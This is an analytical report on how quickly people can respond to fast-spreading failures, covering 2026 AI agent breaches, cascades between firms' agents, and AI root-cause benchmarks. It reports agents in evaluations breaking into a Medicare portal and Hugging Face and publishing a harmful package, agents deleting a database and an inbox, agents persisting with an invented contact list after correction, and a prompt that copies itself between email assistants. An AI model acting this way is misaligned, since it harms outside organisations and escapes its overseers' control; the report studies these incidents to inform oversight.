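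- OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.
- The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, four days after reading the email.

The agent's visit ended long before any of this, so a quicker response would not have reduced what the agent read. But the weakness it found apparently remained, and somebody else could have used it during those 88 days.

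According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That seems right, since Services Australia could have begun checking its own server with very little detail. The agency was not especially quick either. The email offered a briefing, but the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

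The government's own monitoring never caught the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Anthropic: two days of looking, after three months of not looking

Anthropic reviewed its past evaluation runs because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April.

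The earliest incident went unnoticed for between 12 and 16 weeks, but once Anthropic looked, it found the incident in two days. The evidence had been in its own records the whole time. OpenAI likewise found the Medicare breach while reviewing earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, detection took so long mostly because no one had decided to search. How fast the agents worked and how well they hid had little to do with it.

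One of Anthropic's incidents was contained quickly, without human intervention. A Claude model published a harmful software package, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's automatic security checks removed it. In another incident, the model stopped its attack on its own after working out that its target was real.

Anthropic's review also gives the total number of runs, which the incident databases cannot supply. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate comes from one company's cybersecurity tests, which told the models to break into a target and ran without the safeguards on its public products. It is very weak evidence about agents doing office work, and it counts only the breaches that the reviewers found.

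### Where the time went

In the three breaches with usable dates, the developers took longer to notice the breach than to take any later step. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the Hugging Face compromise to the alert of 19 July, and one more day to identify and inform the victim. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before the email, the first 54 of them before OpenAI had documented the breach. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice its earliest incident and, once it had identified all its incidents, three days to send notices.

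Like the published cloud timelines, these figures are biased in both directions, because they leave out agents that a developer stopped inside its own network and breaches that neither the developer nor the affected organisation has noticed. Of the four affected organisations whose monitoring we know something about, three noticed nothing, so developers probably have not found every case.

People had more time to respond to the breaches than to the deletions. In the PocketOS deletion, people could have prevented the damage only before the agent started, so a faster engineer would have made no difference. In the Hugging Face breach, people had hours to limit the spread, and OpenAI had two weeks of warnings before the breach began.

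## Whether agents dealing with other firms' agents leave less time

In the breaches of 2026, one developer's agents got into another organisation's ordinary computer systems. None of those cases involved several firms' agents trading with one another and passing a mistake along. The claim that such trade will leave people less time to respond therefore rests mostly on experiments and on reasoning about how the trade would work.

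### How the window could shrink

Trade between people has built-in delays. A manager approves an order after lunch, a supplier's office stays closed until Monday, and an invoice falls due in 30 days. Few firms adopted these habits as safety measures, but they slow the spread of a mistake, and most of them give somebody a chance to notice it. When agents handle both sides of a deal, a firm can lose both the delay and the chance to notice the mistake.

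An agent may also accept another agent's output too readily. Developers generally don't train language models to question the authority behind an instruction, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government. An agent therefore tends to assume that somebody approved a request it receives from another agent. Two firms' agents can also attach different meanings to a word such as "deadline" or "authorised". An order then passes every format check, and each agent acts on its own reading without raising an error.

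One agent can deal with many counterparties at once, which affects whether a mistake spreads at all as well as how fast. Suppose each firm passes a faulty order to k others, and each recipient catches a share c of such faults. Each failure then causes on average

r = k × (1 − c)

further failures, and the cascade dies out if r is below one. If each firm has one supplier, any checking at all keeps r below one. If each has three, the checks must catch more than two-thirds of the faults.

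Checks at different firms may also fail together. If five firms each have a 30 percent chance of catching a given mistake and their checks are independent, the mistake gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If all five use the same model and it makes the same judgement every time, the figure is 70 percent. Real firms would fall in between. In a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that shared models and suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault.

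Similar agents can cause trouble even when they pass nothing to each other. In a scenario from Reid and colleagues, many households use agents to shop for energy. One company cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. It then raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all leave for the next cheapest company. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes another scenario, in which trading agents herd in an electricity market.

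Finally, nobody may be able to see the whole chain of events. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), an opinion piece by a vice president at Cisco, describes a hypothetical outage in which three agents each respond sensibly to a slow database and together bring it down in two minutes. Engineers then need three days to reconstruct what happened, because no agent logged an error. Cisco sells monitoring products, which is a reason for caution about the example. In the example, one firm owns all three agents and holds all the logs, whereas if the agents had belonged to three firms, each firm would have held only its own agent's logs.

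### A wrong order through five firms

An invented example shows how much these changes could matter. A shop wants 1,000 desk lamps, but its system orders 10,000 from a wholesaler. The wholesaler orders the lamps from a manufacturer, which orders switches from a component maker, which orders plastic from a fifth firm. The order "passes" a firm when that firm has approved and acted on it.

The order passes all five firms in 20 hours if a person at each takes four hours to approve it, or in two and a half minutes if an agent at each takes 30 seconds. In both cases someone at the shop notices the mistake after 15 minutes. Once the order has reached other firms, it takes another two hours to find the right people, agree on what to cancel and cancel it, which brings the response time to two hours and 15 minutes.

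| Arrangement | Time to pass all five firms | Firms passed after 15 minutes | Firms passed after 2 h 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour human approvals | 20 hours | none | none, since the shop has cancelled |
| 30-second agent steps | 2.5 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Agent steps, with a spending limit at the manufacturer | 4 hours 2 minutes, if a person approves the order | 2 | 2 |
| Agent steps, with a three-hour settlement delay at the manufacturer | 3 hours 2.5 minutes | 2 | 2 |

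When people approve each step, the order is still at the shop when someone notices the mistake, and the shop can cancel it without contacting the other firms. When agents handle the steps, the order has already been through all five firms by then, so they have to respond jointly. Faster steps therefore shorten the time the mistake takes to spread and lengthen the time needed to respond to it.

AI agents can outpace the people responding to a failure even if they are much slower than trading software. The most common objection to this kind of argument is that agents can take seconds or minutes to read a message, generate their reasoning and call a tool, whereas Knight Capital's faulty system made about 1,500 trades a second. But five steps take less than two hours and 15 minutes whenever the average step takes less than 27 minutes. Agents that needed five minutes per step would pass the order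 through all five firms in 25 minutes, and the joint response would still come far too late.

Slow agents do help if people respond quickly. Suppose the firms could stop the order ten minutes after it was placed. With five-minute steps, it would have passed through only two of the five firms by then, whereas with 30-second steps it would have passed through all five in two and a half minutes.

The example also depends on when someone notices the mistake. An order for 10,000 lamps looks like any other order, so the shop might not discover the mistake until the lorries arrive a week later. Twenty hours of human approvals wouldn't have helped then, unless an approver had spotted the mistake. Leaving aside what approvers catch, replacing people with agents changes the outcome only if the response time falls between the two spread times, here two and a half minutes and 20 hours. Many response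 times in cloud outages fall in that range, but most detection delays in the 2026 agent breaches were longer, running to weeks or months.

A spending limit can restore much of the lost time. Suppose the manufacturer's agent may not spend more than $20,000 without a person's approval, and the switches for 10,000 lamps cost more than that. The order stops after one minute and waits up to four hours for a decision, by which time the shop has raised the alarm. But an order for the right number of lamps in the wrong voltage would go through without approval. So would a large purchase that the agent split into ten small ones, unless the limit applied to the running total.

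A settlement delay, in which the manufacturer holds every order before acting on it, doesn't depend on recognising the mistake. The order is ready to leave the manufacturer after 90 seconds, so the delay has to be at least two hours, 13 minutes and 30 seconds. A three-hour delay would leave the firms about 46 minutes to spare, but a one-hour delay would only postpone the same result. The manufacturer must also hold its own purchases during that time. If it lets its customers cancel for three hours but buys the switches immediately, it may be left with 10,000 switches that nobody wants.

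The delay also holds up every correct order. The manufacturer bears the cost, while the component maker and the plastics supplier share the benefit. A delay at the shop would protect all five firms, but one at the plastics supplier would protect only that supplier.

### Who has the power to stop it

How long a joint response takes depends partly on whether anyone has authority over the whole chain. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in the system share. The last column of the table applies these tiers to the example.

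| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can stop a failure | The wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation, which governs every agent | that organisation, acting alone | the five firms are departments of one company, and one manager can stop all of the agents |
| Federated governance | several organisations that accept common terms, or a platform that sets them | each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework or platform for what passes between them | the firms trade on one marketplace, which can suspend the orders |
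| Open environments | nobody for the whole, though some participants may adopt common standards | each organisation for its own agents only | each firm has to find and persuade the next |

People with authority over every agent may still not use it in time. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can produce more decisions than human reviewers can examine, so reviewers start approving them out of habit. They recommend that reviewers have the power to stop agents and roll back their actions, and that firms put known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. They also recommend that an agent shut down any agents it started when it is shut down itself.

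Under federated governance, each firm can still stop its own agents but cannot undo what another firm has accepted. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once a supplier has allocated stock or hired a subcontractor, the buyer needs the supplier's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or a court to reverse the deal. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a buyer of server hardware that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only once, when negotiations began, so it misses the correction and several days later closes a deal above the new limit.

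Most of their remedies for this tier put time back into transactions. They suggest human review of high-value purchases, a confirmation of terms before either agent commits, and clearance periods during which a person can still cancel. For markets where many agents might react at once, they suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, and circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges.

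Other remedies would shorten the response. Participants would have to report incidents to one another, because a fault that starts in one firm may do its damage in another that doesn't know the source. The framework would collect data from all participants and look for patterns that no single firm can see. For data leaks, Reid and colleagues suggest that participants agree on a joint response plan in advance. Such a plan would also help with wrong orders.

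In open environments, a firm may not know whom to call, because an agent may carry no identity that leads back to a responsible person or company, and no one can force its owner to provide one. Firms can agree to share information about incidents, but this covers only those that join. Oversight also becomes harder if agents start communicating in shorthand that people can't read. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a readable explanation with each message, but admit that the explanation may not match the agent's reasoning.

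Reid and colleagues write that no single operator could halt a failure that has spread through shared services, so several would have to act together. Tools such as trading halts and the joint response teams used in cybersecurity exist, but the operators have no forum for using them together. It is also unclear who would be liable for the disruption if one operator ordered a halt.

The tiers help identify who could act, but they don't include response times. A marketplace operator with a stop button might take an hour to decide to press it, while five firms that deal with one another every day might settle the matter in ten minutes. A firm can also change tier without noticing. If it builds a customer service agent for human customers and some of them start sending their own agents, it is dealing with agents it knows nothing about.

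### An incentive to answer first

Firms could keep human approvals in place, but an experiment at Microsoft suggests one reason they might not. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customers' agents could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

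Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what the customer's whole request is worth, P is the price, and F is one if the purchase meets every requirement and zero otherwise. A nearly right purchase therefore counts as a loss. When the buyers' agents received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. More choice made the results worse. With 100 search results instead of three, the total fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, by 44 percent for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

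All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If agents buy this way in real markets, a seller whose agent waits for a manager's approval will lose business to one whose agent answers at once. Competition would then push firms to remove the pauses that give people time to respond, even if every firm would prefer to keep them.

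That inference goes beyond what the experiment tested. Its models date from 2025 or earlier and ran in fairly simple agents, and a designer could correct the bias by having the buyer's agent wait for several offers before comparing them. Each purchase also ended with one seller, so the experiment could not show how a mistake spreads down a chain. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently contacted them all, which is mild evidence against the fear that one agent will contact everybody.

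### Do agents correct errors or pass them on?

If agents reliably caught one another's mistakes, a chain of firms would be safer with more agents in it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in a study of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In each of 500 runs, two or three agents answered a question in turn. Each later agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The questions covered ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, and the agents used three different models.

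Jamshidi and colleagues broke each answer into separate claims and scored the answer from zero to one, with higher scores for more unsupported content. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and another language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, a drop of about 36 percent. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents had removed some unsupported claims but lost some correct information.

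A simplified version of their model describes the score h of each agent in the chain as

hᵢ = α × hᵢ₋₁ + δ

where α is the share of the previous agent's error that carries over, and δ is the error that the question itself invites, for instance because it is ambiguous. If α is below one, inherited errors fade. But the score doesn't fall to zero however long the chain is. It settles at δ / (1 − α), so with α at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, it settles at 0.2.

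This is encouraging for teams of agents that revise a document, but it probably has little bearing on trade. Jamshidi's agents could all see the original question, and the answers are in any encyclopaedia. The plastics supplier in the lamp example sees only an order from the component maker. Its agent can't look up whether the order is mistaken, because the mistake was made four firms earlier and concerns what the shop wanted. The agent could still compare the order with the customer's usual ones and query a tenfold increase. Software can make that comparison for every order, which a busy clerk would not, so agents with good records might well catch this particular mistake.

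Other studies found that errors persist when agents build on earlier work. According to Reid and colleagues, Barrak tested a chain of three agents in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) summarises Xie and colleagues' study of six systems for running teams of agents, in which a single planted error could spread through the agents' messages and lead them to agree on a falsehood. The paper also cites Cohen and colleagues, who showed that a malicious prompt could copy itself from one AI email assistant to another.

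The difference is most likely due to the task. Jamshidi's agents had to produce a better answer to a question they could still see, whereas an agent that receives a plan or an order usually has to act on it. Trade between firms mostly involves acting on plans and orders.

Such an error can persist even after people point it out, as happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues describe how four agents were organising an event in 2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, could not find the list and created an empty file with its name, which the others took as proof that the list existed. The error spread even though the models came from different companies. People had plenty of time to notice the mistake, but the agents spent four days looking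 for the list despite being told repeatedly that it wasn't real.

Errors also seem to cluster within the work of a single agent. Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones, using a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the current rate of errors, μ is the rate when there have been no recent errors, and φ is the amount an error at time tᵢ adds to the rate, which shrinks over time. They fitted the model to recorded sessions of coding agents and tested it on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 errors. It predicted the errors better than a similar model with no memory of past errors. It also did better on a second dataset of 950 test runs.

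Yan and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the error labels are provisional. A difficult task could also produce several errors without any of them causing the next, although the comparison allowed for some differences between tasks. If the same pattern occurs in trade, a firm that finds one wrong order from an agent should also hold that agent's other recent orders, which gives the firm more to do when time is short.

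### Whether a deal can be undone

Missing the window to intervene matters less if the firms can reverse the transaction afterwards. Whether they can reverse the payment itself depends mainly on how the money moves. A payer can usually dispute a card payment for months. In the United States, a firm that makes an ACH bank transfer for the wrong amount can generally reverse it within five banking days. An instant transfer in euros arrives within about ten seconds, and the sender normally needs the recipient's consent to get the money back. Most cryptocurrency payments also require the recipient's consent to recover.

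The new payment protocols for agents use these payment methods and don't replace their rules. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is the best-known example. Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, and that it relies on cryptographically signed "mandates". A mandate records what the user has authorised, and can include conditions such as a maximum price. This makes it easier to refuse a payment that plainly exceeds the agent's instructions, and to establish afterwards whether a payment did so. But a mandate only provides evidence about a purchase, and any right to a refund still comes from the payment method, the contract or the law.

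If the shop's system authorised an order for 10,000 lamps and the wholesaler delivered them, the signed record would support the wholesaler, so a card dispute would probably fail.

A refund also doesn't recover plastic that has already been made into lamps. The example contains four sales, and all four sellers have to agree to cancel before the whole order can be unwound. If each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, some firm is left with goods it can't use or a bill it can't pass on.

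Ordinary business credit gives more protection than any of the protocols. A buyer with 30 days to pay can discover a mistake, complain and withhold the money while the two firms argue. If agents pay on the spot because it is convenient, the buyer gives up that leverage. Reversing a transaction can make up for the lost time when the mistake is a duplicate payment or involves goods that haven't left the warehouse, but it helps little with custom work or confidential data. A firm that receives another firm's customer records by mistake can promise to delete them, but the sender can't check that it did.

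### How much agents trade with one another now

Very little trade between different firms' agents seems to exist so far. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and reported that in mid-2026 most companies used agents internally, for work that a person or a test could check. Those that let agents deal with outsiders kept them to narrow tasks, such as extracting information from documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. Few had deliberately connected agents from different departments within the company. The consultations covered only some firms and produced no estimate of how much agents buy or sell.

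The use of agents is further along in consumer purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. Visa and the payments company Stripe have launched similar services. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase. In most of these sales, one agent buys from one shop, so a mistake has few firms to pass through.

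Advertisers and publishers already use software to trade ad space in auctions that an exchange settles in milliseconds, although language-model agents don't yet do the bidding. Those auctions are faster than anything in the lamp example, but the operator of the platform each one runs on can suspend it.

In the closest existing case to the lamp example, only one side uses an agent. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets. According to Reid and colleagues, a person still negotiates for the supplier and can take until the next morning to reply.

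## Whether speed or understanding is the limit

Researchers give two explanations for late responses. One is that beyond a certain speed, no human skill helps. The other is that people usually have enough time but waste it because they misunderstand what is happening. Engineers should slow the failure's spread or stop it automatically if there is too little time to respond, but better displays, records and training may do more good if the problem is misunderstanding.

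### The two positions

Johnson's team argued that speed was the limit for share prices, and Moore's team argued the same for computer worms. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument more generally in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). He described "cybernetic gaps" between the speed of a process and the speed at which anyone can control it, and "ethical gaps", which open when machines run so far ahead of human deliberation that people can't decide in time what the machines should aim for.

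Sandberg's argument comes from control theory. A controller with a delay acts on old readings and overcorrects. If the process speeds up and the controller doesn't, the controller can lose track of it and become worse than no controller. Sandberg thinks this can happen suddenly. He compares the problem to an empire that can't hold a province if rebels can dig in before the army arrives.

According to Sandberg, people at intermediate speeds may have no time to deliberate, but they can still start "cached" actions that they planned beforehand. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Moscow to Washington, just long enough for a telephone call between leaders, but only about five minutes from Islamabad to Delhi.

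Woods and the physician Richard Cook, who studied failures in hospitals and software, argued that understanding is the limit. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Cook argued that complex systems always contain several faults at once and keep working because people adapt. He wrote that every action an operator takes is a gamble, and that it looks like an obvious mistake or success only afterwards. In the 18 aviation cases that Woods describes, the available cues were sometimes too ambiguous for the crew to diagnose the problem. The automation sometimes changed its configuration without making the change clear. It could also compensate for another system's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state, which made recovery harder.

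Both sides accept that people can run short of either time or understanding. Woods's list includes failures that left crews less time for diagnosis than they expected, and Sandberg counts not knowing what to do as one way to lose control. They disagree about which shortage usually decides the outcome, and there is some evidence from past incidents.

### Two tests

One test is how much harm people would have avoided if they had known the cause when the fault was detected, but had still taken as long to coordinate and act. Another is how much they would have avoided if the fault had spread ten times more slowly, but they had stayed confused for just as long. Understanding was the limit if only knowing the cause would have helped, and speed was the limit if only the slower spread would have helped. If neither would have helped much, the fault was far too fast, people noticed it too late, or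 they couldn't reach the controls.

The answers in the table are rough estimates from the published timelines.

| Incident | Harm avoided if people knew the cause at detection | Harm avoided if it spread ten times more slowly | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price swings of about 0.4 seconds | none | little, with about 4 seconds to respond | speed |
| Slammer worm, infections | almost none | probably little | speed |
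| Flash Crash, fall in the futures price | little | much, with 45 minutes to halt trading or reach the seller | speed |
| Iberian blackout, final 84 seconds | almost none | perhaps much, with 14 minutes to switch on equipment by hand | speed |
| Knight Capital | over 90% | about 90% | understanding |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | about 70% of the time to containment | almost none | understanding |
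| Air France 447 | probably all | unknown | understanding |
| European grid split, 2006 | probably all | little, since the same switching would still have overloaded the line | understanding |
| Hugging Face attack, from OpenAI's first alert | probably all | much, since Hugging Face would have caught it earlier | understanding |
| North American blackout, 2003 | perhaps all | most | notice |
| PocketOS database deletion | none | none, if nobody was watching | notice |
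| Medicare portal | none | none | notice |
| AWS, October 2025, original fault | up to a third of the time to containment | almost none, since everything failed at once | access |
| Meta director's inbox | none, since she knew at once | about 90% | access |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | perhaps much | most of the spread | speed and understanding |

Speed was the main limit in four of the 15 incidents, and all four involved machines reacting to other machines. Speed was not the main limit in any of the four incidents with AI agents. The table doesn't show how often each limit applies in general, because it includes only well-documented incidents and has no case of several firms' agents passing a mistake along.

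Even if Slammer had spread ten times more slowly, it would have infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within 100 minutes, and probably most of them in the hour before the filters went up. At Code Red's rate, about 260 times slower than Slammer's, the number of infected machines would have doubled less than twice in that hour.

The slowdown test is also biased towards speed as the explanation when harm builds up at a steady rate, which matters for Knight. Slowing such harm tenfold always prevents 90 percent of it. Knowing the cause prevents as much only if diagnosis took up at least 90 percent of the response time.

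The crew of Air France 447 were confused for about four minutes, until the aircraft hit the sea. With more time, they might have worked out the problem within minutes or remained confused for much longer, so nobody can say how much a slower descent would have helped.

### Hard cases, Knight Capital above all

Slowing Knight's system or knowing the cause of the fault would have reduced the loss by nearly the same amount. The failure looks at first like one of speed, because the system made about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to check by hand, and lost about $10 million a minute. At a tenth of that speed, it would have lost about $46 million over 45 minutes instead of $460 million. At full speed, it would have lost about $30 million if staff had known the cause and had needed one minute to notice the problem and two more to disconnect the faulty server.

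Three things suggest that understanding was the limit. The staff noticed the growing position almost at once and then had most of 45 minutes to respond, which is thousands of times a human reaction time. During that time they made the fault worse by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, a mistake they could have made at any speed. And at a tenth of the speed, the position would have grown more slowly, so they might well have noticed it later.

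A rule for when to disconnect the system would probably have saved Knight most of the money. Disconnecting it required no knowledge of Power Peg, and the SEC faulted the firm for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do so. But the technicians had access to the servers, and the SEC's order describes nobody refusing them permission. They kept searching because they didn't know which part was at fault, and a rule would have let them disconnect the system without finding out. The 97 unread emails suggest a second limit, noticing the problem, since anyone who understood them before the market opened could have prevented the loss.

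The inbox deletion belongs under access, although it looks like a failure of speed by the two tests. At a tenth of the rate, the agent would have deleted about 20 emails instead of 200, but a working stop button on the owner's phone would have had much the same effect. PocketOS is harder to place. Speed would have been the limit with an engineer watching, because nine seconds is too short to understand a deletion and interrupt it, while 90 seconds might be enough. With no engineer watching, the extra time wouldn't have helped.

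Both speed and understanding were limits in Microsoft's outage. Its engineers took three hours to identify the missing servers, and the failures spread across the fleet in less than two hours. Most of the servers would still have been running after three hours if the spread had taken 20. The engineers might also have limited the traffic in time if they had known the cause in the first few minutes, although Microsoft hasn't said exactly when they detected the problem.

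### Stopping a fault without understanding it

People need less understanding to contain a fault than to repair it. This weakens both the view that speed is the limit and the view that understanding is, because a team that can stop a fault without diagnosing it may be fast enough even if it doesn't know the cause. Most of the severe Microsoft Teams incidents that Ghosh and colleagues studied ended without anyone correcting code or configuration.

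A narrow stop requires more understanding of the fault than a broad one. In November 2026 the FAA could halt every departure in the country within about 20 minutes because it didn't have to know where the fault was. Blocking only the two sites that mattered took hours. At Knight, disconnecting all eight servers would have ended the losses whichever one was at fault, while disconnecting one at random would have had a one in eight chance of success.

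A stop chosen without a diagnosis is worth trying if

q × L × G > S + (1 − q) × W

where q is the chance that it catches the fault, L is the harm per minute, G is how many more minutes diagnosis would take, S is the cost of stopping, and W is the extra harm if the stop hits the wrong part. Suppose Knight's staff had 40 minutes of searching ahead of them. At $10 million a minute, disconnecting everything would have saved about $400 million, and a lost morning of business would have cost far less than that. Disconnecting one server at random would have saved $50 million on average.

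W can be large. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water their reactor needed, and E.ON's hurried switching in 2006 overloaded the line it was meant to relieve. Woods found that false alerts led some flight crews to take inappropriate actions. Automatic stops can go wrong too. Sandberg points out that a trigger gives false alarms if it can fire when nothing is wrong, and misses real trouble if the trouble can occur without setting it off. A circuit breaker that stops only the events its designers described in advance can also create a false sense of security.

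After a broad stop, people also have to decide when to restart. They can halt a system knowing only that something is wrong, but to restart it they need some reason to think that the fault is gone or won't spread again. Meanwhile the disruption grows, as it did for the passengers stranded by the FAA's stop.

### How speed makes diagnosis harder

Speed also limits understanding, because a fast failure leaves a poorer record of its cause. Engineers often look for the part that failed first, but monitoring systems take readings at intervals, so parts that fail between two readings seem to fail at the same time. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran into this problem with data recorded once a minute. A standard statistical method for finding causes tests whether changes in one quantity come before changes in another, and it can't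 put fast effects in order at that resolution.

The earlier doubling times show how much information can be lost between readings. At Slammer's early rate, the number of infected machines grew 133-fold in a minute, so readings a minute apart might show one infected machine and then 133, with nothing to indicate which had infected which. With a doubling time of ten minutes, the number grows by only 7 percent between readings, and an engineer can follow the fault from machine to machine.

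A fast failure also produces more symptoms at once. Each failed part can raise its own alarms and send errors to its neighbours, so by the time someone looks, alarms about the consequences far outnumber those about the cause. The excess traffic on Microsoft's surviving servers was a misleading symptom of this kind.

A sudden failure with a single obvious trigger may often be easier to understand than a slow one. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, diagnosed their sudden December fault much faster than the intermittent November one. A fast fault is most confusing when it passes through many parts before anyone can record the order in which it reached them.

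Sandberg adds that faster computers don't necessarily produce better decisions, because decisions must wait for enough evidence. Acting sooner means accepting more uncertainty. In October 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and oil prices jumped because traders or their programs apparently treated it as news. Checking the message would have taken time, and once prices were moving, acting only on the truth was no longer profitable.

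### Whether AI shortens diagnosis

If responders spend most of an incident working out what went wrong, AI that finds causes quickly could save a lot of time. Researchers test this ability on recorded failures. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three large software systems, with over 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. A model has to name some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the time. The best model in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully answered 11 percent of the cases. Anthropic reported 35 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 system card. The newer model scored zero in 136 cases, and Anthropic called the benchmark a simplified proxy because it does little to test reasoning across long chains of dependent services.

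Scores are somewhat higher on another test, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs with IBM. *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives a model the records of an incident in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and asks what caused it. A model that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that were real, so naming one true cause and one false one earns 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47 percent. In late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led the running leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56 percent.

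Longer investigations didn't give better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per case and scored 46 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 percent. Models that investigated longer tended to list symptoms as causes.

The models often consider the right answer and then drop it. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), Qwen3.7-Plus considered the true cause in at least 96 percent of its investigations. Even when it blamed the wrong part, it had usually considered the right one. It also tended to name a fault after its most prominent symptom, much as Microsoft's engineers did when they first blamed "elevated load".

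A correct answer may also rest on incomplete evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports that on one test system GPT-5 diagnosed 68 percent of failures correctly but collected all the required evidence in only 39 percent of its investigations. An engineer under pressure would have to do the remaining checks or trust the answer without them.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 failures. On average, the models found the exact set of causes in 21 percent of cases and named at least one faulty service in 76 percent. In 61.5 percent, they also traced the path from a faulty service to the symptom. Knowing the exact causes helps with repair, but one correct name might be enough to isolate a service and stop the failure from spreading. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests the choice of mitigation as well as the cause, which is closer to what a team needs during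 an outage.

Experience from earlier failures helps a great deal. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 rules drawn from its failures on one installation and tested it on a sister installation with the same kinds of fault. The share of fully correct answers rose from 14 to 36 percent. In a separate comparison, deleting an instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly raised the share from 14 to 24 percent. They suspect this helped because the first readings in a test window often still show the previous fault. AWS's engineers had a similar problem when the effects of one failure caused the next. The tests were small, with 78 cases on the sister installation, and rules from old failures may not help much with a new kind of fault.

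These benchmarks also skip part of the work. Gopal and Krishnan's system received the correct half-hour of data and the number of causes to find. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that supply the time of the fault and a fixed window of data. In a real outage, someone has to work out when the trouble began, which can be the hard part.

### Time saved

Accuracy is much better documented than time saved. Gopal and Krishnan couldn't report how long their system took from start to finish. Hugging Face said that language models cut its analysis of the July attack from days to hours, but this is one company's estimate of work done after the attack. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) gives durations for 120 runs at a Swedish network equipment company, along with six practitioners' judgments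 of the reports. However, the failures came from nightly tests, which are less urgent than a live outage.

A simple calculation shows when an imperfect tool would help. Suppose it is right with probability p, engineers take c minutes to check its suggestion, and they would need G minutes to diagnose the fault without it. A wrong suggestion also misleads them for w minutes. The expected diagnosis time is then

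c + (1 − p) × (G + w).

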